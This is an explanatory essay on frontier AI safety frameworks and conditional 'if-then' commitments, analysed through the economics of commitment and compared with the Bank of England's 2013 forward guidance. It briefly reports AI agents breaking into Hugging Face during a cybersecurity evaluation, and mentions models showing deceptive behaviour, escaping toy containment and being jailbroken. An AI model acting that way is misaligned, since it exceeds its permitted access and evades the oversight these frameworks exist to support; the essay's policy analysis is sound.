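# Committing in advance to how AI capabilities will be handled

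## Conditional commitments and the case for deciding in advance

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, expect some of their future models to have dangerous abilities. A model might, for instance, give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computer systems without human direction. A developer can decide how to handle such an ability before any model has it, or wait until one does, when the developer has test results and a product nearly ready to sell.

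Since 2023, most of the leading developers have chosen, at least on paper, to decide early. Each has published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous and the protection each requires. The main part of these frameworks is the conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay if they are not. X is the capability threshold. Y can include filters on what users may ask, limits on access, monitoring, and security against theft.

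### One commitment taken apart

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave a detailed worked example about chemical and biological weapons in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute.

The trigger in his example, which he calls a "tripwire," is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, the person has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A "substantial chance" might mean anything above 10 percent.

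Someone then has to find out whether a model has crossed that threshold. The ideal evaluation would give novices basic equipment and the model, and compare their success at building the weapon with that of a control group who had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, since it would involve making and releasing weapons. Researchers can approximate it by having participants attempt steps of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in, but this is slow and expensive, and in 2024 most evaluations only tested whether a model could answer questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on such a test is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well isn't necessarily close to it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests show that a model is close to the threshold.

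A few months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) added the idea of "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. One such test would check whether the model can guide an amateur through every step of a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon of concern. If the model passes, no practical test could then reassure the developer, who should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability.

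The example requires two safeguards. The developer must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice out of the model, and it must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) securely enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot manage both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice, that probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, since there is little point in training a model that the developer would not be allowed to keep.

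The delay gives the promise its force, and the condition distinguishes it from an unconditional pause, which stops development whatever the tests find. A statement of values, such as a pledge to put safety first, doesn't specify any observation that would oblige the company to act, so nobody can show that the company has broken it. A conditional commitment also differs from a forecast because it doesn't predict whether or when the capability will arrive, and because a forecast can be wrong without anyone breaking their word. Developers do not always make these distinctions clear. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that a model named Astra had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company's framework as "a guide" for tracking capabilities and planning a response,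 which is considerably weaker than a promise.

### METR's proposal and Karnofsky's case for it

The idea took shape at METR (then called ARC Evals), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections they would need, how they would test, whether they would pause if the protections were not ready, and how outsiders could check all this. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content, and Karnofsky helped with the framing. Anthropic adopted both the name and the design, and the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short, and it edited its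 post in October 2023 after readers worried that it would seem to offer such policies as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause.

Karnofsky argued in 2024 that people who disagree about the danger of AI can sign the same conditional commitment. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon will expect costly safeguards soon, while those who think such capabilities are remote or imaginary will expect to pay for little beyond some testing. Evaluators can also use the commitment to decide what to test for, managers can plan around it, and regulators can later draw on practices that companies have already tried. He did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities" in the long run, and he wrote that regulation, and probably international coordination, would have to follow.

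By his own later account, Karnofsky expected the promise of delay to do less than its wording suggests. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. The promise was meant to act as a "forcing function", because a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will work to avoid the embarrassment of lacking it. He wrote this after joining Anthropic and leading the revision that removed its pause commitment, so he had a reason to remember it that way. But the earlier texts partly support his account, because both include a way out of the promise.

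### The escape clause

An escape clause is a condition, written in advance, under which a commitment stops applying. It is meant to address the worry that cautious developers will slow down while reckless ones carry on, which could leave the world no safer or even less safe. Karnofsky's version allows a developer to stop adhering if a rival that does not adhere is close to building more capable models.

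METR's version requires much more. The developer must believe that other companies' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and it must have exhausted the alternatives, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. Few companies would lightly admit in public that they are doing something dangerous, whereas Karnofsky's wording lets a developer invoke the clause when a rival gets close, which in a tight race could be most of the time. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's own clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", while the second applied if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

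METR's version also has gaps. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, said in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that companies' obligations in such an emergency still needed to be defined in more detail, including what would count as advocating for state intervention. Karnofsky raised a more fundamental objection in 2026. He describes a "grey zone" between the point where a developer can no longer show that the risk is low and the point where it can persuade others that the risk is high. A developer that invoked the clause inside that zone would be raising an alarm it could not substantiate, and he thinks the zone may be very wide.

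### The main frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with safeguards grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds: High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024 and, according to the company's *Frontier Safety* page, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. That month, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced an Advanced AI Scaling Framework to replace the company's earlier one.

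METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine of them set capability thresholds and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development, so some frameworks contain no conditional commitment in the full sense.

### Reasons to decide early

No launch date depends on the rule for handling a capability that doesn't exist yet. A developer that waits until the capability exists will decide after paying for the training run, with customers expecting the product and competitors close behind. Setting the rule early ought to keep those pressures out of the decision.

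It does so only in part. Karnofsky reports that as Anthropic prepared for its higher thresholds he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, because its policy would otherwise have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Still, the rule had fixed the consequence in advance, and the pressure had moved to the measurement. (Whether a company will still want to follow its rule when the time comes is a further problem, which economists call time inconsistency.)

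The need for lead time is a stronger argument. Strong security and reliable refusals take long preparation, and a developer that starts work when the capability appears will be late. According to Painter, company leaders tend to see the teams advancing capabilities as essential to the business and the safety and security teams as a nice addition, but they hire for safeguards once, under a written rule, missing ones can hold up the next model. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) on weapons topics without something very like its policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal made it hard for any of them to decline. This is an insider's judgement, with no comparison company to check it against, and he is unsure that the result justified the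 effort. It is still better evidence than there is for the other arguments for deciding early.

*ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a commentary on METR's proposal, valued published commitments partly because they help other developers act well and help outsiders predict what a company will do. This depends on precise wording, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found the commitments too vague for outsiders to easily predict company decisions or determine whether a company had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 percent on the assessment's scale, three times the current median.

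### Reasons to decide late

A developer that waits to decide knows more, because it can see what the model does and which safeguards work on it. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that many of the evaluations and safeguards favoured at the time could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

A rule written early may also address the wrong danger. METR's 2023 post used two main examples, biological weapons and "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles in the wild. By February 2025 Painter had come to think that automated AI research was the more important turning point, and recalled that the first policies had not covered it. In December of that year METR listed automated AI research among the threats that frameworks most commonly address, and autonomous replication among those that only some frameworks evaluate.

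For the most extreme capabilities, nobody can yet say what the safeguard would be. METR acknowledged in 2023 that adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, and suggested that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause until they came. Anthropic's earlier policies set aside standards called ASL-4 for higher capability levels, but Williams and Freund point out that the company never clearly defined them. A promise to have unknown safeguards ready comes close to a promise to stop, and a company that does not intend to stop will eventually have to rewrite it. According to the commentary on METR's proposal, nobody knows how to write such a policy so that it is predictably neither far too aggressive nor very weak.

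Karnofsky replies that developers are not waiting for thorough cost-benefit analysis before they build more powerful systems, so they should not wait for it before committing to safeguards. This answers the demand for complete research, but it does not show that a badly aimed rule is better than none. Whether it is depends largely on how easily a developer can correct the rule. All twelve frameworks that METR examined allow for revision, which lets a company fix a bad threshold but also drop an inconvenient one.

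### Slipping standards and the imagined rule of 2020

People get used to new AI capabilities. An ability that would have alarmed researchers five years ago becomes an ordinary product feature, and the level of capability at which anyone would call a halt keeps rising. A rule written early is supposed to guard against this.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online post, proposes that developers behave as if they had written their rules some years ago. Its example is a hypothetical rule from 2020 that would pause development if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or displayed some degree of agency, meaning the ability to pursue a task through its own actions. The post argues that models have since done all of these things, or nearly, so developers should pause at least until safety researchers agree on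 safeguards and developers have put them in place.

Such a rule might have stopped harmless systems. "Some degree" of agency would cover a program that can search the web and fill in a form. As late as January 2024, a RAND study cited in Karnofsky's primer found that existing AI did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. The post anticipates part of this objection and says developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, rather than wait until it definitely is. But Karnofsky doubts that testing will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability, and if he is right, a low enough bar for "potentially" would stop almost every system.

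The post's list was also written with hindsight, after models had met its terms or come close, so it cannot show what a careful drafter in 2020 would have chosen.

The containment trigger has held up better than the one about agency. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework by the following month. A rule that treated toy escapes as serious might have forced earlier work on containment. Yet a drafter in 2020 could hardly have known which of the two triggers would prove useful and which would only have been a burden, and that counts in favour of deciding late. The argument from slipping standards still holds, but more narrowly than the post suggests. A written rule cannot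 stop a company's standards from changing, but it gives outsiders a dated text to measure the change against. For the largest developers, such texts exist only from September 2023 onwards.

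## Why a promise about future conduct may not be believed

A written rule gives outsiders a standard to judge a developer by, but the developer still has to decide whether to follow it when a model crosses a threshold. By then it has built the model and has a fairly good idea of what a delay would cost. Economists and political theorists studied promises of this kind in wage bargaining, central banking and the drafting of constitutions for decades before anyone applied their work to AI. They focused mostly on the promiser's incentives when the time comes to keep the promise, because even a sincere promise can fail.

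### When the best plan stops being the best

The economics paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain to show why such a promise may not be believed. Suppose a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would build somewhere else. But they can work out that once the houses are standing, the better policy will be to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes.

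Patents raise the same problem. The prospect of a monopoly encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, society would do better to let everyone copy it. Few people would seriously propose abolishing patents on that ground, because they can see that doing so would discourage future inventors.

Kydland and Prescott also model the problem formally with two periods. What people do in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period chooses the best policy taking people's earlier behaviour as given, and so ignores how expectations of that policy affected the behaviour. Waiting gives the best overall result only if those expectations change nobody's behaviour, or if the changes make no difference to the outcome.

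Their main application was inflation. They assumed that

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

where u is unemployment, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. A policymaker can push unemployment below its natural rate only by producing more inflation than people expect. One who is free to choose each time will be tempted to do this, people will learn to expect it, and on average the term in brackets will be zero. The country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment. Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules, and that the reason is "not that they are stupid or evil". Each decision was the best one available when they took it.

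An AI developer similarly benefits from its promise early on, when cautious researchers may be more willing to work for it, legislators may see less need for a law, and rivals may feel less pressure to rush. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the developer has already had most of those benefits and has yet to face the drawbacks of the delay. Anyone who foresees this will discount the promise from the start. Even a developer that intends to keep its word then loses the benefits, because outsiders can't distinguish it from one that doesn't.

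In *Ulises revisitado*, the social theorist Jon Elster describes a firm that would like to promise that any layoffs will go by seniority, since workers who feel secure stay longer and produce more. But a firm in trouble usually wants to dismiss its least productive workers, whatever their seniority. The workers know this, so they don't believe the promise and quit more often, which lowers productivity and makes trouble more likely. The firm can make the promise credible by allowing a union, which will hold the firm to it but will also push for higher wages.

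People also go back on their plans for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone else's expectations. Anger, craving or the mere nearness of a reward can overwhelm a plan. Elster follows psychologists who think that people value a reward t years away at 1/(1 + kt) of its full worth. If k is 1, a reward of 6 in five years is worth 1 today and a reward of 10 in seven years is worth 1.25, so a person plans to wait for the larger one. Five years later, the smaller reward is worth 6 and the larger only about 3.3, so the person takes the smaller. If people discounted by the same proportion every year, the order would never change. Company leaders may well be prone to this reversal as a launch approaches, but Elster warns against treating a collective as a large individual. The flood-plain problem applies more safely to companies because it doesn't depend on weakness of will.

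### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a person can make others believe a statement about what he will do by making it true. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see all this, he has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

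The usual picture of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. On Elster's definition, which Verbeek (2007) sets out, a person commits herself when she acts now in a way that leaves her fewer options later. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists the ways of doing this: removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or keeping oneself from learning that they exist. The list doesn't include making a firm resolution. According to Verbeek, Elster takes a person to prefer whatever she chooses, so nobody can choose against her own preference, and Ulysses needs the rope because a resolution wouldn't hold him. Many people would say that this is too strict, and that they sometimes keep a promise simply because they gave it. But an outsider has no good way of knowing which companies are run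 by such people.

Ulysses' order to tie him to the mast would have been useless if his crew had untied him when he asked. Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza on this point: the crew obeyed Ulysses' earlier order by refusing his later ones, and kings likewise instruct their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks the law. A person can usually find someone else to enforce a commitment. Elster argues that a society mostly cannot, because nothing stands outside it except international bodies with powers of enforcement. A company is better placed than a society because courts, governments and contracting parties all stand outside it.

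Elster later became more sceptical that rule-makers bind themselves. In *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he repeats the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that nobody in politics tries to bind himself, only other people. Elster thinks this is too stark but close to the truth, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. Much the same may be true inside companies. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's policy was useful partly because it made it hard for other teams to refuse safety work. A rule can do that even if the company's leaders remain free to change it.

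In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) also says that a threat is less credible if the other side can see a loophole or any other means of escape. Vague limits have a similar effect, because if nobody has defined precisely what triggers a punishment, both sides will have an interest in deciding that nothing has triggered it. An AI developer, its investors and its customers may all prefer to find that a model falls just short of a threshold.

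People who back down from a commitment need an excuse, and Schelling thought the best one was to reinterpret the original commitment persuasively enough that they don't seem to be retreating. Elster gives the example of de Gaulle, who wanted French voters to elect the president directly. He used neither of the constitution's amendment procedures and instead called a referendum under an article that most jurists thought did not apply to amendments, so formally he had not defied the constitution.

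### Costs paid before and costs paid after

A company can also try to show that it is serious by spending money. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished this from commitment in his work on how states make threats credible. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes leaders who tie their hands, by arranging to suffer at home if they back down, from leaders who sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling that was common in earlier work.

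A developer that publishes a framework is trying to tie its own hands. The framework costs little to publish, and breaking it hurts the developer only if somebody objects. Money already spent on a safety team is a sunk cost. It is some evidence that the developer cares about safety, but the money is gone whether or not the developer keeps its promise.

In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilisation sends both kinds at once. The state pays for the troops whatever happens, and having them makes it more likely to win a war, which also changes its later choice. Once he allowed for this, bluffing became possible. Work on safeguards also combines the two kinds of signal. The developer pays for it in advance, and it shortens any later delay, which makes the promise easier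 to keep.

### A worked example

Suppose a model crosses a threshold and the developer has promised to hold it back. Using invented numbers, say the developer loses 4 by holding back if its main rival does the same, and 10 if the rival goes ahead, because customers leave. Breaking the promise brings a penalty P of 3, made up of lost reputation and any legal consequences. The developer's share of the expected harm from releasing the model also adds a loss of 2.

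| What the rival does | Cost of keeping the promise | Cost of breaking it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Keeps the promise |
| Goes on | 10 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Breaks the promise |

The promise holds in both cases only if P + 2 is more than 10, so P must exceed 8. If P is below 2, the promise fails in both. If P is between 2 and 8, whether the promise holds depends on the rival.

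The developer may have to decide before it knows what the rival will do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability r, its expected loss from holding back is 4r + 10(1 − r), or 10 − 6r. With P at 3, this is less than 5 only if r is more than five-sixths, or about 83 percent. That is a lot of confidence to ask of companies that compete for the same customers. If the rival faces the same losses and has made the same promise, each may do what it expects the other to do, so both may hold back or both may go on. Raising P to 5 means each needs to be only just over 50 percent sure that the other will hold back.

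A developer can also reduce the cost of the delay. If that cost is proportional to the delay's length, preparing safeguards early enough to cut the delay by more than half lowers the cost from 10 to below 5. The promise then holds even if the rival continues, with no change in the penalty. This may be the example's most practical result, because a developer can start work on safeguards without anyone else's agreement.

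Keeping the promise may be the wrong thing to do, because tests can be wrong. The example has so far ignored this possibility. Suppose that releasing the model does society harm of 40 if the danger is real and none if it isn't, that delay does harm of 10 either way, and that when the trigger goes off, the danger is real with probability q. Releasing the model regardless then does harm of 40q on average, while a rigid rule always does harm of 10, so the rule is better only if q exceeds one quarter. That threshold is low only because these numbers make the harm from a dangerous release four times the harm from delay. A buffer of the kind Karnofsky proposed lowers q, because it triggers the safeguards before tests have confirmed the danger.

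Judgement could do better than either policy. When q is one half, society loses an average of 20 from always releasing and 10 under the rigid rule. Someone who could find out whether the danger was real, and who held the model back only when it was, would reduce the average loss to 5. The developer is probably the best informed candidate, but it has the wrong incentives. It bears a tenth of the harm, or 2 of the expected 20, so even if it knew the danger was real it would bear only 4 of the 40. With no penalty for release, that is no more than it would lose by delaying if the rival also waited, and much less than the 10 it would lose if the rival went ahead.

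### Credibility against flexibility

A promise with an escape clause can be better than one that holds in all circumstances. If the rival releases an equally dangerous model, much of the harm may happen anyway, and a delay could leave society worse off by 10 while preventing very little harm. A designer worried about reckless rivals might therefore want a penalty between 2 and 8, which produces a promise that holds only while the rival waits.

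In one model of a central bank, the government deliberately appoints a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps inflation lower on average, but the bank responds less well to shocks in the economy. The government can still dismiss the banker, but it incurs a penalty if it does. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the government leaves the banker alone. In an extreme shock it would be, so the banker gives way to avoid being dismissed. The larger the penalty, the less often this happens, and with no penalty the appointment wouldn't commit the government to anything.

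To use METR's escape clause, a developer has to admit that its own scaling is unsafe, which is a strong deterrent. Karnofsky's clause has almost no deterrent. OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a clause about rivals. How strongly a developer is deterred from using such a clause matters at least as much as the circumstances the clause covers.

Later economists have tended to look for a mixture of rules and discretion. Orphanides (1999), in a Federal Reserve paper, found that when discretion offers some useful flexibility, a rule is best only under certain circumstances. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) studies people who expect both to be tempted to spend and to learn something useful about their needs, and finds that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. By analogy, a developer might set a few safeguards that nobody may waive and leave everything above them to judgement.

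Making a rule too hard to change is also risky, because people who can't loosen it may abandon it altogether. Elster quotes Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought it less dangerous to provide an easy, methodical way of changing the form of government than to try to make that form permanent.

### What the example leaves out

The example describes a single decision, but companies make many. A developer that wants people to believe its next promise has a further reason to keep this one, which in effect raises P. Schelling suggested dividing a large promise into a series of small ones, so that each side can test the other with little at stake. He also advised against defining a transgression by a single critical point, because a threat to respond to each small step is easier to believe. Frontier safety frameworks mostly do the opposite by naming a few thresholds,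 so the first real test of a promise can come when much is at stake.

In the example, the developer also has only two choices, to release the model or hold it back. In practice, it could release the model to a few trusted customers, remove some features, or delay for a month rather than a year. These options make a promise easier to keep, but they also make it harder to tell whether the developer has kept it.

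The developer also has private information. It often runs the tests, so outsiders may never find out that a model crossed the threshold. If they would notice a breach only half the time, the developer expects only half the penalty, and P has to exceed 16 rather than 8 for the promise to hold in both cases. Outsiders don't know the developer's costs either, so they can't calculate how large P must be.

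Finally, a promise can be partly believed. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best possible plans but abandons them with a fixed probability, which the public knows. Most companies probably have something like this "quasi commitment". In the example, with q at one half, the developer keeps its promise half the time and society's average loss is 15, which is worse than the 10 under a rigid rule but better than the 20 from always releasing.

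### Raising the penalty or removing the choice

A public statement is the easiest way to raise P, because it puts the company's reputation at stake. Schelling pointed out that this works only if people can see both the promise and whether it was kept. A developer that publishes its thresholds but not its test results meets only the first condition. The audience must also object when a promise is broken. Employees and journalists may punish a broken safety promise, but investors may be relieved.

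An outside judge makes breaches harder to hide. Elster cites an example from Schelling's later work, a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. Patients could write a letter incriminating themselves and leave it with the clinic. One doctor addressed his to the state medical board, confessing to drug use and asking it to revoke his licence. The patients then took laboratory tests at random times, and if a test found cocaine, the clinic sent the letter. Patients had no say in the test result or in whether the letter was sent. An AI developer could do something similar by letting an independent evaluator decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and publish the answer.

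Delegation goes further by giving the decision itself to somebody else, who might be a board committee or an outside trustee with the authority to stop a release. How believable this makes the promise depends on whether the company can take the power back. Elster contrasts Hungary, which in 1989–90 created a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's laws, with Romania, whose assembly in 1991 provided for overturning its own constitutional court's decisions. A more independent delegate makes the promise more believable, but is also more likely to use the power one day against the people who granted it, a risk few companies would accept lightly.

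A developer could also sign a contract under which it forfeits money if it breaks its word. Schelling noticed a weakness in this kind of arrangement when he described a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. The seller can pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. A contract binds only as long as somebody with the right to enforce it wants to, and customers waiting for a new model would be poor enforcers. Making the same bet with many people helps, since it is expensive to renegotiate with all of them.

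The law can give someone the right to enforce a promise. Schelling remarked that corporations have a "right" to be sued, which lets them make promises that others will rely on. When a developer only publishes a framework, it is often unclear who could sue over a breach. A statute can specify who may sue, set the penalty, and put rivals under the same duty. But governments can change statutes. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new rules for economic policy should take effect only after two years, so that nobody could change the rules to deal with an immediate problem.

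Reciprocal promises change what the rival does but not P. In the example, if the rival reliably holds back, the loss from delaying falls from 10 to 4. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to cheat. If they split the sum into many small gifts and take turns, neither risks more than one small gift at a time. Developers could likewise agree on short delays or shared tests before attempting anything larger, provided each could check what the other had done.

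### Five questions for each case

These arguments suggest what to look for when a developer, or a central bank such as the Bank of England in 2013, has to act on an earlier promise.

- Was the trigger clear? In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Schelling notes that it had not fixed the basic amounts beforehand, so nobody could have seen afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything.
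- Who judged it? A developer that runs its own tests and interprets them itself can avoid breaking its promise by deciding that the condition was never met.
- Who could change the rule? Elster reports that when India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution, which was perfectly legal. In Norway, one parliament must propose an amendment and a later one adopt it. A company that can rewrite its framework in an afternoon never needs to breach it.
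- What did breaking it cost? The answer should name who imposed the cost and how much it hurt, since criticism that changes nobody's behaviour adds very little to P.
- Did rivals face the same rule? A unilateral commitment that survives while competitors are also waiting, or are far behind, has passed only the easier test, where delay costs 4.

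## A threshold promise outside AI: the Bank of England in 2013

In August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its main interest rate until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Like a developer with a frontier safety framework, it chose a measurable threshold in advance and told the public what it would do before and after unemployment reached it. The Bank thought the threshold was probably about three years away, but unemployment passed it in six months.

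### The promise and its knockouts

The rate, known as Bank Rate, had been at 0.5 percent for more than four years and could hardly go lower. Unemployment was close to 8 percent, and a recovery had only just begun. The Bank worried that the first good news would lead people to expect higher borrowing costs too soon, which could weaken the recovery. It decided to try forward guidance, a public statement of how a central bank expects to set interest rates in future.

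In the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), the Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set the rate, compared three kinds of guidance. A vague phrase such as "for an extended period" would add little to what people already knew. A date would be easy to understand, but the right date would change with the economy, and if the committee moved it, people might think it had simply gone back on its word. The committee therefore tied its guidance to economic conditions. It would stop applying if any of three "knockouts" occurred:

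- The committee judged it more likely than not that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead would be 2.5 percent or more, against a target of 2 percent.
- The public's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer "sufficiently well anchored".
- The Financial Policy Committee, a separate group responsible for financial stability, judged that low rates were a significant threat to that stability and that regulators could not contain it by other means.

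These are escape clauses. The Bank saw a weakness in the first, because the committee's inflation forecast depended partly on its own estimate of the economy's spare capacity, and if that estimate was wrong, the forecast might not give a warning. The second knockout therefore relied on outside evidence, such as surveys and market prices, and the third gave the decision to a different committee, which had to make its judgement public.

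The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) record that eight members voted for the guidance. Martin Weale voted against it because he wanted a shorter time horizon for the first knockout, but he said he would apply the framework as adopted.

### A threshold but not a trigger

The Bank of England distinguished between a threshold, at which it would only reconsider the rate, and a trigger, at which it would have to start raising the rate immediately, whatever the circumstances. The committee rejected triggers for all its conditions because no single indicator can sum up the state of an economy. It accepted that, as a result, people would be less sure what it would do at 7 percent and the guidance might influence them less.

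A capability threshold in an AI framework is usually closer to what the Bank called a trigger, because a developer that crosses one is supposed to have particular safeguards in place. OpenAI describes its framework as "a guide", which is closer to what the Bank called a threshold.

The Bank was also cautious about the period before the threshold, writing that the committee "intends not to raise" the rate. *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), from the OBR, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, summarised this as a statement that the Bank "will not consider raising" it, which is noticeably firmer. A careful reader of the original could have seen the difference, but most borrowers were never going to read it.

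### Why unemployment, and why 7 percent

The committee wanted to know how much spare capacity, or slack, remained in the economy. While there was plenty, it could keep rates low without pushing up inflation. But nobody can observe slack directly, so the committee needed a proxy.

Economic growth was one candidate, but statisticians revise the figures heavily. Since 1993, first estimates had shown annual growth rising above 3 percent four times, and revisions removed two of those rises within six months. By 2013 the revised data showed five such rises, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. The unemployment rate was steadier and widely understood, and its published figures rarely changed much.

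Unemployment was then 7.8 percent. Bank staff estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that its medium-term equilibrium was about 6.5 percent, and that wage pressure would tend to build below that level. The committee expected to need to start withdrawing support before unemployment fell that far, so it chose a threshold between the two figures.

Productivity was the main unknown. Output per worker had been exceptionally weak since the financial crisis, and the committee's members disagreed about why. If it recovered along with demand, firms could produce more without hiring many people, unemployment would fall slowly, and rates could safely stay low for longer. If it stayed weak, unemployment would fall quickly and the committee would consider raising rates sooner. Carney, the Bank's governor, wrote to the Chancellor that the threshold was "robust to this uncertainty".

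### Two and a half years early

In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), the committee thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7 percent before the third quarter of 2016 as after it, and expected the rate to stay above 7.5 percent for the rest of 2013. The following table shows what happened, using the official three-month averages.

| Three months to | Unemployment | The Bank's position once it had the figure |
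|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 7.8% | August: even odds of reaching 7% by the third quarter of 2016 |
| August 2013 | 7.7% | November: a two-in-five chance by the end of 2014 |
| October 2013 | 7.4% | January: likely "materially earlier" than it had expected |
| November 2013 | 7.1% | February: likely by spring, and new guidance published |
| December 2013 | 7.2% | March: the August guidance still in force |
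| February 2014 | 6.9% | May: the August guidance no longer applies |

The November odds come from the Bank of England's *Inflation Report November 2013*. City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* called them "a radical shift", but they were still much too cautious.

The Bank's growth forecast for 2013, about 1.5 percent, was close to the first estimate of 1.9 percent. But productivity barely improved, so firms met the extra demand by hiring, and almost half a million more people found work in the six months after the announcement.

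By the Bank's reasoning in August, this combination pointed towards an earlier rate rise. In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), the committee instead concluded that the economy still had slack worth 1 to 1.5 percent of national output. About half of this was unemployment above its equilibrium rate, which staff had lowered slightly to 6 to 6.5 percent. Most of the rest was people in work who wanted longer hours, whom the unemployment rate doesn't count.

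The committee then published guidance for the period after the threshold, without setting a new unemployment figure. It would aim to use up the slack in the economy over two to three years while keeping inflation close to 2 percent. It saw room for further recovery before the first interest rate rise, expected any rises to be gradual, and thought rates would settle well below their pre-crisis average of 5 percent.

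Long-term unemployment had fallen unusually fast, which gave the Bank a reason to lower its estimate of equilibrium unemployment, though doing so just as unemployment neared the threshold may look suspicious. Inflation had also dropped to 2 percent sooner than expected, and pay was growing slowly. Neither of these facts depended on the staff's estimate, and both suggested that there was no hurry to raise rates. The Bank probably made the right decision, though it had to look well beyond its chosen indicator to reach it.

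### Kept, but hardly tested

The Bank kept the literal terms of its promise. It left the rate at 0.5 percent until unemployment had fallen below 7 percent, and then reconsidered. It also kept checking the knockouts and found that none had occurred. In the November and February forecasts, the probability attached to the first knockout was about one third, well below the 50 percent that would have cancelled the guidance.

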